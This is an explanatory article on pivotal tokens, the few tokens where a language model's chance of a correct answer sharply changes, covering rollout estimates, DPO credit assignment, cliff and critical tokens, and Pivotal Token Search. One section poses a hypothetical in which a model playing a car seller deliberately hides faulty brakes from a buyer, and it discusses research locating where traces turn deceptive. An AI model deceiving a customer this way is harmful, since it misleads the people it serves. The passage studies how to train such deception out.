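# Training language models on pivotal tokens: locating and changing the points where reasoning turns

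## Why a few tokens can decide how a response ends

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model uses the prefix, which is the prompt plus everything it has written so far, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one token from that distribution and adds it to the prefix. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer. This text is the reasoning trace, and the trace and the final answer or action together form a trajectory.

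Because a language model samples each token randomly, the same prompt can lead to a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Most differences between two such runs are only in wording. But at some positions a single token, called a pivotal token, sharply changes the chance that the response will succeed. Researchers look for pivotal tokens to learn where reasoning goes wrong and to train models at those positions. Nearly all the training results come from mathematics, where an answer key shows whether a response is correct. Most research on deception has located these positions but not yet trained models on them.

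### The outcome probability of a prefix

The outcome probability of a prefix is the chance that the model reaches a stated outcome when it continues from that prefix. When the outcome is a correct answer, we call this the success probability. To estimate it, we sample many continuations, called rollouts, and compute the fraction that reach the outcome. A procedure called the outcome judge labels each finished rollout, using an answer key for a mathematics problem or a test suite for code.

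Write *x* for the prompt and *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ for the tokens so far. The outcome probability after token *t*, and the change that the token caused, are

$$p_t = \Pr(\text{outcome} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t), \qquad \Delta_t = p_t - p_{t-1}.$$

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, call the same quantity "potential". They note that it resembles the value function in reinforcement learning, which estimates the reward to expect from a given situation. Potential depends on the model and its sampling settings as well as the text, so a different model continuing the same half-finished solution would have a different chance of finishing it correctly.

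The probability before a token is an average of the probabilities after it, over every token the model might have drawn, each weighted by its chance π of being drawn:

$$p_{t-1} = \sum_{w} \pi(w \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \Pr(\text{outcome} \mid x, y_{<t}, w).$$

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) based their measurements in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* on this relation. It implies that the gains and losses at any one position average to zero, so a token can help only where some other possible token would have hurt. It also implies that a token the model was almost certain to write cannot matter much, because its Δ cannot exceed one minus its probability. An improbable token does not necessarily matter either, since it may only be an unusual choice of word.

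In an example from Bigelow and colleagues, a model asked to name the British head of state might begin by writing that the current year is 2021, which leads to Queen Elizabeth, or 2024, which leads to King Charles. When they tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, they found that less obvious tokens, including punctuation marks and spaces, could also change the outcome. On one question from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the correct answer (Robin Tunney) was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, when the probability shifted sharply to a wrong answer (Mia Sara).

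A more direct test is to remove the suspect token and resample. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, took failed solutions, found the first token at which the probability of success fell significantly, and resampled from just before and just after it. On GSM1K, a set of grade-school math problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 60% of the time from just before the token and 23% from just after. They used fresh rollouts for this comparison, so the gap does not simply repeat the sampling noise that may have helped flag the token.

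### Two pivotal tokens in one solution

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), by Abdin, Eldan and colleagues at Microsoft, popularized the idea with a problem from MATH, a collection of competition questions. The problem gives a cubic equation with roots *a*, *b* and *c*, and a second cubic, *x*³ + *rx*² + *sx* + *t* = 0, with roots *a* + *b*, *b* + *c* and *c* + *a*. The task is to find *t*. The product of the second cubic's roots is −23, and *t* is the negative of that product, so the correct answer is 23.

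Abdin and colleagues took one correct solution by OpenAI's GPT-4o and estimated the success probability after every token from 529 independent completions, which gives a typical error of about two percentage points. GPT-4o's chance of solving the problem from the prompt alone was 0.31. Two tokens in the solution changed the success probability by 0.2 or more.

| | "negative" | "(a" |
|---|---|---|
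| Probability of the token itself | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Probability of the likeliest token at that position | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Success probability before the token | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Success probability after the token | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Change | +0.51 | −0.24 |

(That 0.31 appears both as the starting success probability and as the probability of "negative" is a coincidence.)

The first pivotal token comes where the solution explains what *t* corresponds to. GPT-4o wrote "the negative of the product of the roots", although "product" was about twice as likely as "negative" at that position. By the averaging relation, "negative" contributes 0.31 × 0.93, or about 0.29, of the 0.42 chance of success, so "product" can have led to success at most roughly a fifth of the time. Always choosing the most likely token would therefore have led to the worse path here.

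GPT-4o began the formula on the next line with "(a", the start of (*a* + *b*)(*b* + *c*)(*c* + *a*). That expression contains no error. A plausible reading is that it leaves out the product's minus sign, which then has to be restored at the end of the calculation, and in some of the rollouts it was not. By the same arithmetic as before, the alternatives to "(a" led to success about 98% of the time, so this time the most likely token was the better one.

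The solution still ended correctly after the second token. The changes over the whole response must add up to 0.69, the rise from 0.31 to 1. "Negative" added 0.51 and "(a" subtracted 0.24, so all the other tokens together added a net 0.42 in smaller steps. The two pivotal tokens therefore did not decide everything, but they accounted for the only sharp changes, and one of these was a drop within a solution that any answer key would mark as right.

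Success probability often drops partway through a correct solution. Bachmann and colleagues sampled 128 solutions to each problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and kept the correct solutions to problems that the model sometimes failed. They counted a solution as monotonic if its success probability never fell by more than 0.1 between consecutive steps. Across six models, only 15% to 45% of the correct solutions were monotonic. Some of the apparent drops must be noise, since estimates from 128 rollouts per point have errors of several percentage points, but noise probably doesn't explain most of them. Ko and colleagues, who accounted for noise, found that 32.4% of the traces with at least one significant drop still reached the correct answer.

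### What whole-response training rewards

A common way to improve a model is to show it pairs of responses and train it toward the better one. A preference pair consists of two continuations of the same prefix, one preferred and the other rejected. In ordinary use the prefix is just the prompt and the continuations are complete responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method of that name, DPO, as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first fits a separate model of what people prefer and then trains against it. DPO minimises a single loss over the pairs:

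$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(m(y_w) - m(y_l)\bigr)\bigr], \qquad m(y) = \beta\,\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr].$$

*y*_w is the preferred response and *y*_l the rejected one, π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before training began. The quantity *m*(*y*) measures how far training has raised a response's probability above its probability under the reference, and 𝔼 is an average over all the pairs. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference. Pairs get more weight the more wrongly the model currently ranks their two responses.

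The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The DPO gradient multiplies every term by the same weight, which is set for the whole pair. Training therefore pushes up the probability of every token in the preferred response and pushes down the probability of every token in the rejected one, regardless of how much each token affected the outcome. If the two responses open with identical text, those terms cancel, and the effect starts at the first token that differs. The loss in whole-response DPO does almost nothing to address credit assignment, the problem of deciding how much each token or step contributed to the outcome and so how strongly training should change it.

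Suppose the GPT-4o solution is used as a preferred response in training. Training raises the probability of the helpful token "negative", but it also raises the probability of "(a", which made the solution less likely to succeed. Abdin and colleagues observe that the push on "(a" would be strong because the token was improbable. This follows from how models turn scores into probabilities, which makes the slope of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score equal to one minus its current probability. A token at 0.99 therefore hardly moves, while one near zero gets nearly the full push. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, proved that the gradient from a single token is bounded above and below by multiples of this factor at every layer of the network. Their proof concerns a reinforcement learning method, but the same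 log-probability term appears in DPO. The factor is 0.69 for "negative" and 0.88 for "(a", so the harmful token gets a push roughly a quarter stronger than the helpful one.

Many tokens in the rest of the solution had probabilities of 0.1 or less, including ordinary words such as "polynomial", "important" and "Plug". None of these changed the success probability sharply, yet each receives close to the maximum push. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of imbalance in reinforcement learning, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a set of logic puzzles. Among the tokens that a training step was supposed to make more likely and that already had a probability above 0.75, slightly fewer than half became more likely, because pushes on improbable tokens elsewhere in the batch outweighed the pushes on them.

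Abdin and colleagues also object to how the loss treats two responses after they diverge. Where the responses first differ, both candidate tokens follow the same prefix, so comparing their probabilities makes sense. A hundred tokens later, the two texts may contain quite different algebra. The probability of the next word in one then has little to do with the probability of the next word in the other, but the loss still adds both up.

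Whole-response training still works. Bachmann and colleagues prove that, over all correct solutions, each further token on average raises the success probability or leaves it unchanged, so rewarding every token in a correct solution is right more often than wrong. Enough data should also correct errors like the one at "(a", because solutions that take the other token at that point succeed more often and are therefore rewarded more often, which makes that token more likely relative to "(a". But this takes more examples, and the number needed probably grows with the length of the response. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, calls equal credit for every token a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter trajectories. Zhang puts a grade-school solution at around 500 tokens and the average competition solution by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning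 model, at around 23,000. A single judgment of right or wrong provides much less information about each token in the longer text.

There is also some evidence that DPO can partly identify which tokens deserve credit by itself. *From r to Q* (2024) reports an experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter model after ordinary whole-response DPO. For each token in an answer, the researchers compared the trained model's probability with the reference model's. When they inserted false details about a job and its salary into an answer, the tokens that stated the falsehoods stood out from the rest. This result is encouraging, but it is qualitative and concerns a short text with a plain factual error. The token "(a" is a harder case because the text contains no error at that point. It was harmful because of what GPT-4o tended to write next, which can be seen only by running the continuations.

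### The same question about deception

A few tokens can also decide whether a response is honest. Suppose a model plays a used-car seller who has a private list of the car's faults. Its reasoning trace contains an accurate review of the list, the buyer's question and the price, followed by a decision not to mention the faulty brakes. The reply is then polite, fluent and misleading. Should training penalise the whole trajectory, or only the point where it turned towards deception?

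Penalising the whole trace requires only a label on the finished output, and it still applies when a trace drifts gradually toward deception with no single turning point. But it also lowers the probability of the accurate reading of the faults and the sensible attention to the buyer's question, which would have been just as useful in an honest reply. The opposite error matters at least as much. If the model decided to deceive the buyer but happened to change course and reply honestly, whole-trajectory training would reward the decision to deceive, just as it rewards "(a" in the correct solution.

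Penalising only the turn would avoid both errors, provided that the turn exists and can be found. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) provide the measurement this requires. They use rollouts to estimate how the deception rate changes as a trace unfolds, just as others estimate success. They did not train the language models on the turns they found, so the case for doing so rests mostly on an analogy with mathematics. The analogy is imperfect because a wrong sum usually follows from the steps written above it, whereas a model may deceive whether or not the decision appears in any particular sentence.

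## Measuring which tokens change the outcome

An estimated success probability is *K*/*N*, where *K* is the number of successes among *N* rollouts from the same prefix. A second batch of rollouts would usually give a different *K*. Testing whether a token changed the outcome therefore means comparing two noisy estimates, and existing definitions of a pivotal token differ mainly in how they handle the noise.

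### The noise in a rollout estimate

Rollouts from a fixed prefix are independent of one another, and each succeeds with the same probability *p*. The typical error of the estimate, its standard error, is then

$$\text{SE}(\hat p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

The standard error is largest when *p* is 0.5 and shrinks as *p* approaches 0 or 1. At 0.5 it is 0.063 with 64 rollouts, 0.044 with 128 and 0.022 with 529, so halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. Six successes in 8 rollouts and 48 in 64 both give an estimate of 0.75, but the first has a standard error of 0.15 and the second 0.05. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) raises this problem for models that learn to score reasoning steps. They are usually trained to predict the ratio *K*/*N* as though it were the true probability, so a model that fits it closely may be fitting sampling noise.

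The effect of a token is a difference between two estimates, which is noisier than either one because their variances add:

$$\text{SE}_t = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{t-1}(1-\hat p_{t-1})}{N} + \frac{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{N}}.$$

With 64 rollouts from each of two neighbouring tokens and a success probability near 0.5, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.088, so sampling noise alone could easily produce a fall of 0.1.

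Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested this arithmetic on real models in *Forking Fast*. They resampled two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions, generating 1.77 billion tokens. For two questions, they collected 1,000 rollouts at each point, split them into subsets, and measured how much the subsets' estimates disagreed. If sampling is the only source of noise, the disagreement should shrink as *N* to the power −0.5. The fitted power was −0.49. With hundreds of rollouts, the jagged curves became smooth almost everywhere, with sharp changes remaining at only a few positions. At least for short multiple-choice reasoning, then, most of the jaggedness measured with few rollouts is sampling noise, but a minority of tokens do matter.

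### Three definitions of a token that matters

| | Pivotal token in the Phi-4 example | Critical token | Cliff token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Abdin and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Ko and colleagues |
| Rule | Success probability changes by 0.2 or more | First token with a score of 0, with all later scores below 5% | Success probability falls by more than 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors |
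| Direction | Up or down | Down | Down |
| Rollouts per token | 529 | 64 | 64 |
| Solutions covered | Right or wrong | Wrong only | Right or wrong |

Abdin and colleagues used a fixed cut-off. With 529 rollouts per token, a change of 0.2 near the middle of the range is about 6.5 standard errors, so noise would practically never produce one. With only 64 rollouts, a token that had no effect would cross the same cut-off, in either direction, about once in 40 tries. Ko and colleagues criticise fixed cut-offs for ignoring noise. This objection is fair in general but matters little in the Phi-4 example.

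Abdin and colleagues also stress that pivotal tokens are often not mistakes. In one example, the model could clear the fractions from an equation by multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn or by cross-multiplying. Both methods are valid, but this model was more likely to reach the right answer when it cross-multiplied.

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "critical token" in *Critical Tokens Matter*. It applies only to solutions that ended in a wrong answer. They ran 64 rollouts from every token and called the fraction that succeeded the token's correctness score. The critical token is the first one that scores 0 and is followed only by tokens that score below 5%. In their opening example, no rollout that continued from the critical token, "owed", reached the right answer, while an alternative such as "paid" made a right answer much more likely.

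A score of 0 does not prove that success has become impossible. A prefix with a true success probability of 4.6% would still give 64 failures in a row one time in 20. The condition on later tokens excludes many of these cases. If the true probability stayed at 4%, about a quarter of the later estimates would show four or more successes, so one would soon exceed the 5% limit.

The critical token also need not be the one that did the most damage. Suppose one token cuts the success probability from 0.6 to 0.1 and another, some lines later, cuts it from 0.1 to 0. Lin and colleagues' rule picks the later token. Ko and colleagues designed the cliff token to pick the earlier one. A token is a cliff if

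$$\hat p_{t-1} - \hat p_t > 0.1 + 1.645 \cdot \text{SE}_t.$$

The base of 0.1 is the largest fall that Bachmann and colleagues allowed in a monotonic solution. A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 about 5% of the time, so if a token truly lowered the success probability by exactly 0.1, the rule would flag it in about 5% of measurements. The smallest fall that the rule can flag varies from 0.180 to 0.241 because the standard error depends on the two estimates.

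One of Ko and colleagues' examples is a solution by Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to a problem from the 2025 AIME. At one token the estimated success probability fell from 0.69 to 0.34. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.69 \times 0.31}{64} + \frac{0.34 \times 0.66}{64}} \approx 0.083,$$

which puts the threshold at 0.1 + 1.645 × 0.083, or about 0.236. The fall was 0.35, so the token is a cliff. It would also count as pivotal under the 0.2 rule, but it is not a critical token, because about a third of the rollouts after it still succeeded. A later token in the same solution took the estimate from 0.44 to 0.16. Its threshold is about 0.227 and its fall 0.28, so it passes as well.

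### False alarms in a long solution

A rule that is strict enough for one token can still produce false positives when researchers apply it to hundreds. Suppose a token has no effect, so the true success probability is 0.5 both before and after it. The two estimates will still differ by chance, and their difference has a standard error of 0.088. The token passes the cliff test if the estimated probability falls by more than about 0.24, or 2.7 standard errors, which happens by chance about 3 times in 1,000. A solution that stayed near 0.5 for 500 tokens would therefore contain one or two cliffs on average even if no token mattered. The false-positive rate drops quickly as the true probability moves away from 0.5, to roughly 1 in 10,000 at 0.9.

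Adjacent comparisons also share an estimate, so one estimate that is too low by chance creates an apparent fall at that token and an apparent rise at the next. Lin and colleagues' condition on later scores rules out such brief dips, whereas the cliff rule compares only two neighbouring positions.

Ko and colleagues applied their rule to seven models: three sizes of Qwen3, three sizes of Llama 3 and one Gemma 3 model. Each model wrote one solution to each of 230 problems: 100 from GSM1K, 100 from MATH500 (a 500-problem subset of MATH) and all 30 from the 2025 AIME. The researchers kept every solution, right or wrong, and found 709 cliff tokens in the resulting 1,610 traces. The work took about 4,000 GPU-hours, which explains why they used 64 rollouts per token and not several hundred.

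The number of cliffs depends heavily on the base. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 leaves 202 cliffs, and raising it to 0.3 leaves 120. Ko and colleagues rejected 0.2 because it missed many tokens that clearly triggered a failure. But with a base of 0.2, noise near the middle of the range would pass less than once in 10,000 tokens, so some of the 507 cliffs removed by raising the base from 0.1 to 0.2 were probably noise.

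The rule also misses some failures, because a success probability must reach at least 0.18 before it can fall by that much. More than half of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest Llama model, never reached that level. On the AIME problems, its success probability stayed below 0.05 throughout all 30 solutions, and none contained a cliff. Cliff tokens therefore describe how a model fails only on problems that it could have solved.

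### Critical tokens and visible mistakes

Lin and colleagues found that the critical token, where success becomes impossible, usually differs from the error that human annotators mark. They studied 200 wrong solutions by Llama-3-8B, half to grade-school problems from GSM8K and half to problems from MATH. All of the MATH solutions and 99 of the GSM8K solutions contained a critical token. This is unsurprising, because a solution can hardly succeed once it has stated a wrong final answer, so nearly every wrong solution must contain a first token that makes success impossible. The critical token differed from the annotated error in 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH solutions.

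Even for plain calculation errors, the two differed in 57% of cases on GSM8K and 80% on MATH. The most common critical tokens were numbers on GSM8K (32 of the 100) and operators such as plus signs on MATH (31). Function words like "the" and "of" made up about a fifth of each set.

When the two positions differed on GSM8K, the critical token came before the marked error in 33 cases and after it in 32. On MATH, it came before the error in 56 cases and after it in 31. If the critical token comes after the error, the model could still have corrected the mistake for a while after making it. If it comes before, the model had already set up the calculation in a way that it would almost certainly get wrong. Its probability of success was then already low before it wrote the error, so the error itself barely lowered it.

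Similarly, in Ko and colleagues' AIME example, the solution contained a miscalculated value, 443, but neither of its two cliff tokens was in that number. Finding the first false statement in a solution is therefore different from finding where the probability of success drops, and training data based on one would often target a different token than data based on the other.

### Replacing or deleting the token

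If a token causes a failure, removing it should restore some chance of success. Lin and colleagues cut each wrong solution just before its critical token, blocked that token, and had the model sample a different one from the rest of the distribution. They measured pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* rollouts is correct. Pass@1 was about 30% and pass@64 rose above 90% on both datasets. Both scores were zero by definition when the critical token was kept.

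This is strong evidence that good alternatives existed at these positions. Ordinary resampling wouldn't necessarily find them 30% of the time, though, because blocking the token also removes the model's preference for it. If the model would have written the critical token nine times out of ten, unblocked rollouts from the same point would succeed only about 3% of the time. Ko and colleagues' results are consistent with this: when they resampled from just before the critical token without blocking it, their seven models averaged 5% to 15% on GSM1K and 5% to 10% on MATH500.

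Lin and colleagues did not compare their replacements with replacements at random positions. In *Finding the Cracks*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) later ran two comparisons that help address this gap, using Llama-3.1-8B and 100 wrong GSM8K solutions. In the first, they located critical tokens by exhaustive search under a slightly looser rule. Replacing those tokens corrected more solutions than sampling new ones from the start with the same number of attempts. In one problem, 7,000 of 10,000 spectators were men, and the rest were women and children, with five times as many children as women. The model treated all 3,000 remaining spectators as women and answered 15,000 children. When the researchers replaced the word "woman" with "remaining", the model set up the right equation and answered 2,500.

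Their second comparison used a method that finds candidate tokens with less computation. They reworded the question, attached the original solution, and marked each position where the model's most likely token no longer matched the token in the solution. Replacing tokens at these positions improved accuracy far more than replacing random tokens. The gain therefore depends on which tokens are replaced, although the comparison tested tokens found by rewording, not critical tokens under the exact rollout definition.

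For cliff tokens, Ko and colleagues used the deletion test described in the previous section, with 64 fresh rollouts on each side of the first cliff. Reusing the rollouts that flagged a token would exaggerate its effect on average, because the cliff test selects tokens partly for chance drops in estimated success. For example, if a token has no effect, the true success probability might be 0.5 both before and after it. By chance, 40 of the 64 rollouts before it could succeed and only 24 of the 64 after it. The estimates would then be 0.63 and 0.38, and the token would pass the cliff test. Reusing those rollouts would give a fall of 0.25, but new ones would show a fall of about zero.

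The table gives the pass@1 that Ko and colleagues measured with fresh rollouts on traces that ended in a wrong answer.

| Model | GSM1K, before cliff | GSM1K, after cliff | Traces | MATH500, before cliff | MATH500, after cliff | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.43 | 0.28 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.38 | 0.36 | 4 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.63 | 0.38 | 20 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 21 |
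| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.23 | 21 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.59 | 0.32 | 20 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.52 | 0.20 | 31 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 22 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.67 | 0.49 | 8 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 14 |

The effect is large and clear for the Llama models. On GSM1K, Llama-3.1-8B has a gap of 0.37, with a 95% interval of 0.23 to 0.50. The evidence is much weaker for the two larger Qwen3 models, which have only four traces each on GSM1K, and the gap for Qwen3-4B is 0.02. Each of these tokens had shown a fall of at least 0.18 when the rule flagged it, so a smaller average gap in the fresh rollouts means some of the original fall was noise.

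Ko and colleagues also emphasise that pass@64 from just before the cliff was 1.0 in every setting. This adds little, because a prefix with a success probability as low as 0.18 would fail 64 times in a row only about three times in a million. The scores after the cliff are more informative. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH500, pass@64 was 0.67, so in a third of the traces none of the 64 attempts recovered once the cliff token was in place.

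In wrong solutions, deleting the first cliff restored more success than deleting the critical token in 18 of 19 settings. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, the averages were 43% for the cliff and 12% for the critical token. The definitions make this result likely, because a cliff can occur only while the model still has a reasonable chance of success, whereas a critical token may come long after that chance has mostly gone. The result still supports the view that the two rules identify different stages of the same failure, and that anyone trying to prevent it should look at the earlier stage.

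### Traces that succeed after a cliff

Of the 1,610 traces, 358 contained at least one cliff, and nearly half of those contained several. Of the 358, 32.4% still reached the correct answer. In the AIME example, the estimated success probability fell to 0.16 after the second cliff, then rose to 0.80 when Qwen3-4B wrote "But wait" and began to check its arithmetic.

Self-correction of this kind does happen, but the 32.4% needs no special explanation, because a token that leaves a success probability of 0.34 will by definition lead to a correct answer about a third of the time. Averaged over all 358 traces, Ko and colleagues' fresh rollouts from just after the first cliff succeeded about 37% of the time, close to the share of the original traces that succeeded.

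The share of successful traces rose with model size, from 28% for Qwen3-0.6B to 52% for Qwen3-8B and from 23% to 35% across the Llama models. Ko and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at recovering. False alarms probably account for part of the pattern, since some successful traces may never have had a real fall to recover from. In the fresh rollouts, the fall at the first cliff averaged about 0.23 over the 242 failed traces but only about 0.11 over the 116 successful ones. For Qwen3-8B's 13 successful traces on MATH500, the fall was 0.05, with an interval that includes zero.

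### Deterministic, uncertain and sampled-off cliffs

Ko and colleagues sorted cliffs by how the model came to write the token. They first checked whether it was the greedy token, the one with the highest probability at that position. They then computed the entropy of the whole distribution over next tokens,

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v) \log p_t(v),$$

which is zero when the model is certain and grows as it spreads probability over more options. They set the dividing line at 0.0561, the lowest entropy possible when the greedy token has a probability of 0.99. Below that line, the greedy token must have a probability above 0.99.

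A deterministic cliff is a greedy token, meaning the model's most likely one, that falls below the line, so the model was almost certain to write it. An uncertain cliff is a greedy token above the line, where other tokens also had a real chance of being picked. A sampled-off cliff is a token above the line that was not the most likely one but was sampled by chance. Only six of the 709 cliffs fell outside these types. The table gives each type's percentage of a model's cliff tokens, with the range for all tokens in the traces for comparison.

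| Model | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.8 | 41.9 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.4 | 36.1 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9 | 34.4 | 17.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.0 | 28.8 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.8 | 25.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0 | 25.2 | 52.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.2 | 29.8 | 21.4 |
| All tokens, range over models | 64–78 | 20–32 | 2.5–4.8 |

Sampled-off tokens are rare in ordinary text but make up more than half of the cliffs in every Llama model. At these cliffs, the model gave another token a higher probability, and that token was usually better. When Ko and colleagues replaced the sampled token with the greedy one at Qwen3-8B's 17 sampled-off cliffs, the success probability rose at 15 of them. The model families differ partly because each model used its developer's recommended sampling settings, and the Qwen3 settings excluded more of the unlikely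 tokens.

The falls measured at the deterministic cliffs must come from noise or from some artefact in how the rollouts ran. Each was at least 0.18, but the averaging relation in the previous section implies that a token's effect cannot exceed one minus its probability, which here is less than 0.01. With the sampling used, the true effect is zero. All seven models used top-*p* sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a set share of the probability, between 80% and 95% in this study. When one token has more than 99%, it is the only one kept, so every rollout from just before that token begins with it, and the true success probabilities before and after it are equal.

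About 207 of the 709 cliffs, or 29%, are deterministic, based on the published shares. Some of the other cliffs must be false alarms too. If noise affects all kinds of token equally, false cliffs should be spread over the three types in the same proportions as tokens in general, about 70% of which are deterministic. Roughly 40% of all reported cliffs would then be false: about 70% for Qwen3-8B, a third for Llama-3.1-8B and an eighth for Llama-3.2-1B. This estimate is crude because noise also depends on how close the success probability is to 0.5, but it matches the fresh rollouts, in which the falls held up well for the Llama models and shrank most for Gemma and the larger Qwen3 models.

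In both families, larger models have a higher share of deterministic cliffs and a lower share of sampled-off ones. Ko and colleagues conclude that as models grow, their errors come less from chance and more from tokens they predict with near certainty. Another possible explanation is that larger models have fewer real cliffs on these problems, so false alarms make up more of the total. Ko and colleagues also found that Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B nearly always choose the same token at each other's deterministic cliffs, which they attribute to a bias shared across the family. But two related models are likely to agree on almost any token to which one of them assigns 99% probability, whether or not it affects the answer.

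## Finding pivotal tokens with fewer rollouts

Running rollouts from every token shows in detail how the success probability moves, but the cost grows with the square of the response's length. A rollout from position *t* in a response of *T* tokens has to generate roughly the *T* − *t* tokens that remain. With *N* rollouts from every position, the total number of tokens is

$$N \sum_{t=1}^{T} (T - t) \approx \frac{N T^2}{2}.$$

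With 64 rollouts per token, Lin and colleagues generated an average of 581,425 extra tokens for each wrong GSM8K response and 7,613,942 for each MATH response. By the formula, those averages correspond to responses of about 135 and 490 tokens. A 23,000-token solution, the average length Zhang gives for DeepSeek-R1 on competition problems, would need about 17 billion extra tokens. Lin and colleagues decided that rollouts would take too much computation for a whole training set, so they switched to contrastive estimation, which compares the probabilities that two specially trained models give each token.

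Ko and colleagues break down their 4,047 GPU-hours by benchmark. On Nvidia's A100 chips, a GSM1K trace took about half an hour, a MATH500 trace three hours and an AIME trace seven and a half. They had already reduced the computation in two ways. They stopped measuring a trace once its estimated success probability had stayed at 0 for 20 consecutive tokens, and they cut off AIME rollouts at 4,096 tokens, so a continuation that needed more tokens could not count as a success.

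### Pivotal Token Search

Abdin and colleagues avoid most of these rollouts with Pivotal Token Search (PTS), a binary search over the response. It needs an outcome judge and a threshold for how large a change in the probability of success must be to count. The search starts with the whole response as one segment.

1. Estimate the success probability just before the segment and just after it.
2. If the two estimates differ by less than the threshold, stop searching this segment.
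3. If they differ by at least the threshold and the segment is a single token, record that token as pivotal.
4. Otherwise, split the segment in two and repeat the procedure on each part.

Neighbouring segments share a boundary, so an efficient implementation stores each estimate and reuses it.

The table lists the true success probabilities for two invented examples, each an eight-token segment from the middle of a longer solution. The threshold is 0.2, and every split is at the midpoint.

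| Tokens of the segment written so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rise | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A rise and a fall | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In the example with one rise, the search compares the estimates at the two ends, finds a change of 0.50 and splits the segment. The estimate after token 4 is 0.30, so the rise comes later and the search drops tokens 1 to 4. The estimate after token 6 is 0.80, which rules out tokens 7 and 8. One more estimate, after token 5, shows that token 6 caused the rise. The search makes five estimates instead of one at each of the nine positions. Without reusing stored values, its seven comparisons would need fourteen estimates.

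The saving is much larger in a long response. With a single pivotal token among 512, the search needs estimates at only 11 positions, compared with 513 for testing every position. Gradual drift requires more estimates, because the search must also split any segment whose small changes add up to 0.2. But if the success probability never falls, it can rise by at most 1 in total, so at most five segments of any one length can reach the threshold, and the search needs fewer than 40 estimates.

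### What the search misses

In the other example, token 4 raises the success probability by 0.35 and token 7 lowers it by 0.25. Both are pivotal, but the probability rises by only 0.10 over the whole segment, from 0.50 to 0.60, so the search stops after its first comparison and finds neither.

Abdin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, stating that PTS returns only pivotal tokens and finds all of them if the success probability is "near-monotone", meaning that it moves almost entirely in one direction. If the probability never falls, the change across a segment is at least as large as the change at any token inside it, so the search never discards a segment that contains a pivotal token. Small reversals don't matter if the total change stays above the threshold. The search keeps a segment containing a rise of 0.35 if the net fall across the rest of the segment is at most 0.15, but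 here the fall was about 0.25.

Whether the search finds these tokens also depends on where the splits fall. If an earlier split had fallen after token 4, the search would have examined the two halves separately and found both pivotal tokens, because one half changes by +0.35 and the other by −0.25.

PTS also misses some kinds of tokens more often than others. A correct solution ends with a success probability of exactly 1, so the model must have recovered from every harmful token along the way, and each recovery can hide the drop before it. In the cubic-equation example, if a segment began between "negative" and the harmful token "(a" and ran to the end of the solution, its success probability would go from about 0.95 to 1. PTS would discard the segment and miss "(a". In correct solutions, PTS is therefore more likely to miss harmful tokens than helpful ones, even though these harmful tokens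 are the ones that whole-response training wrongly rewards. In wrong solutions, PTS is more likely to miss helpful tokens whose effect was cancelled out by a later mistake.

### Noise in the search

PTS finds only pivotal tokens if it has exact probabilities, but in practice it has to estimate them. Asankhaya Sharma's open-source version of PTS defaults to a threshold of 0.2 and 10 rollouts per estimate, according to its documentation as of May 2025, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms (2025). With 10 rollouts, a token that has no effect will reach the threshold about half the time when the success probability is near 0.5, compared with about one time in 40 with 64 rollouts. Users can change the number of rollouts, but pairs made with the default probably include many tokens that do not matter.

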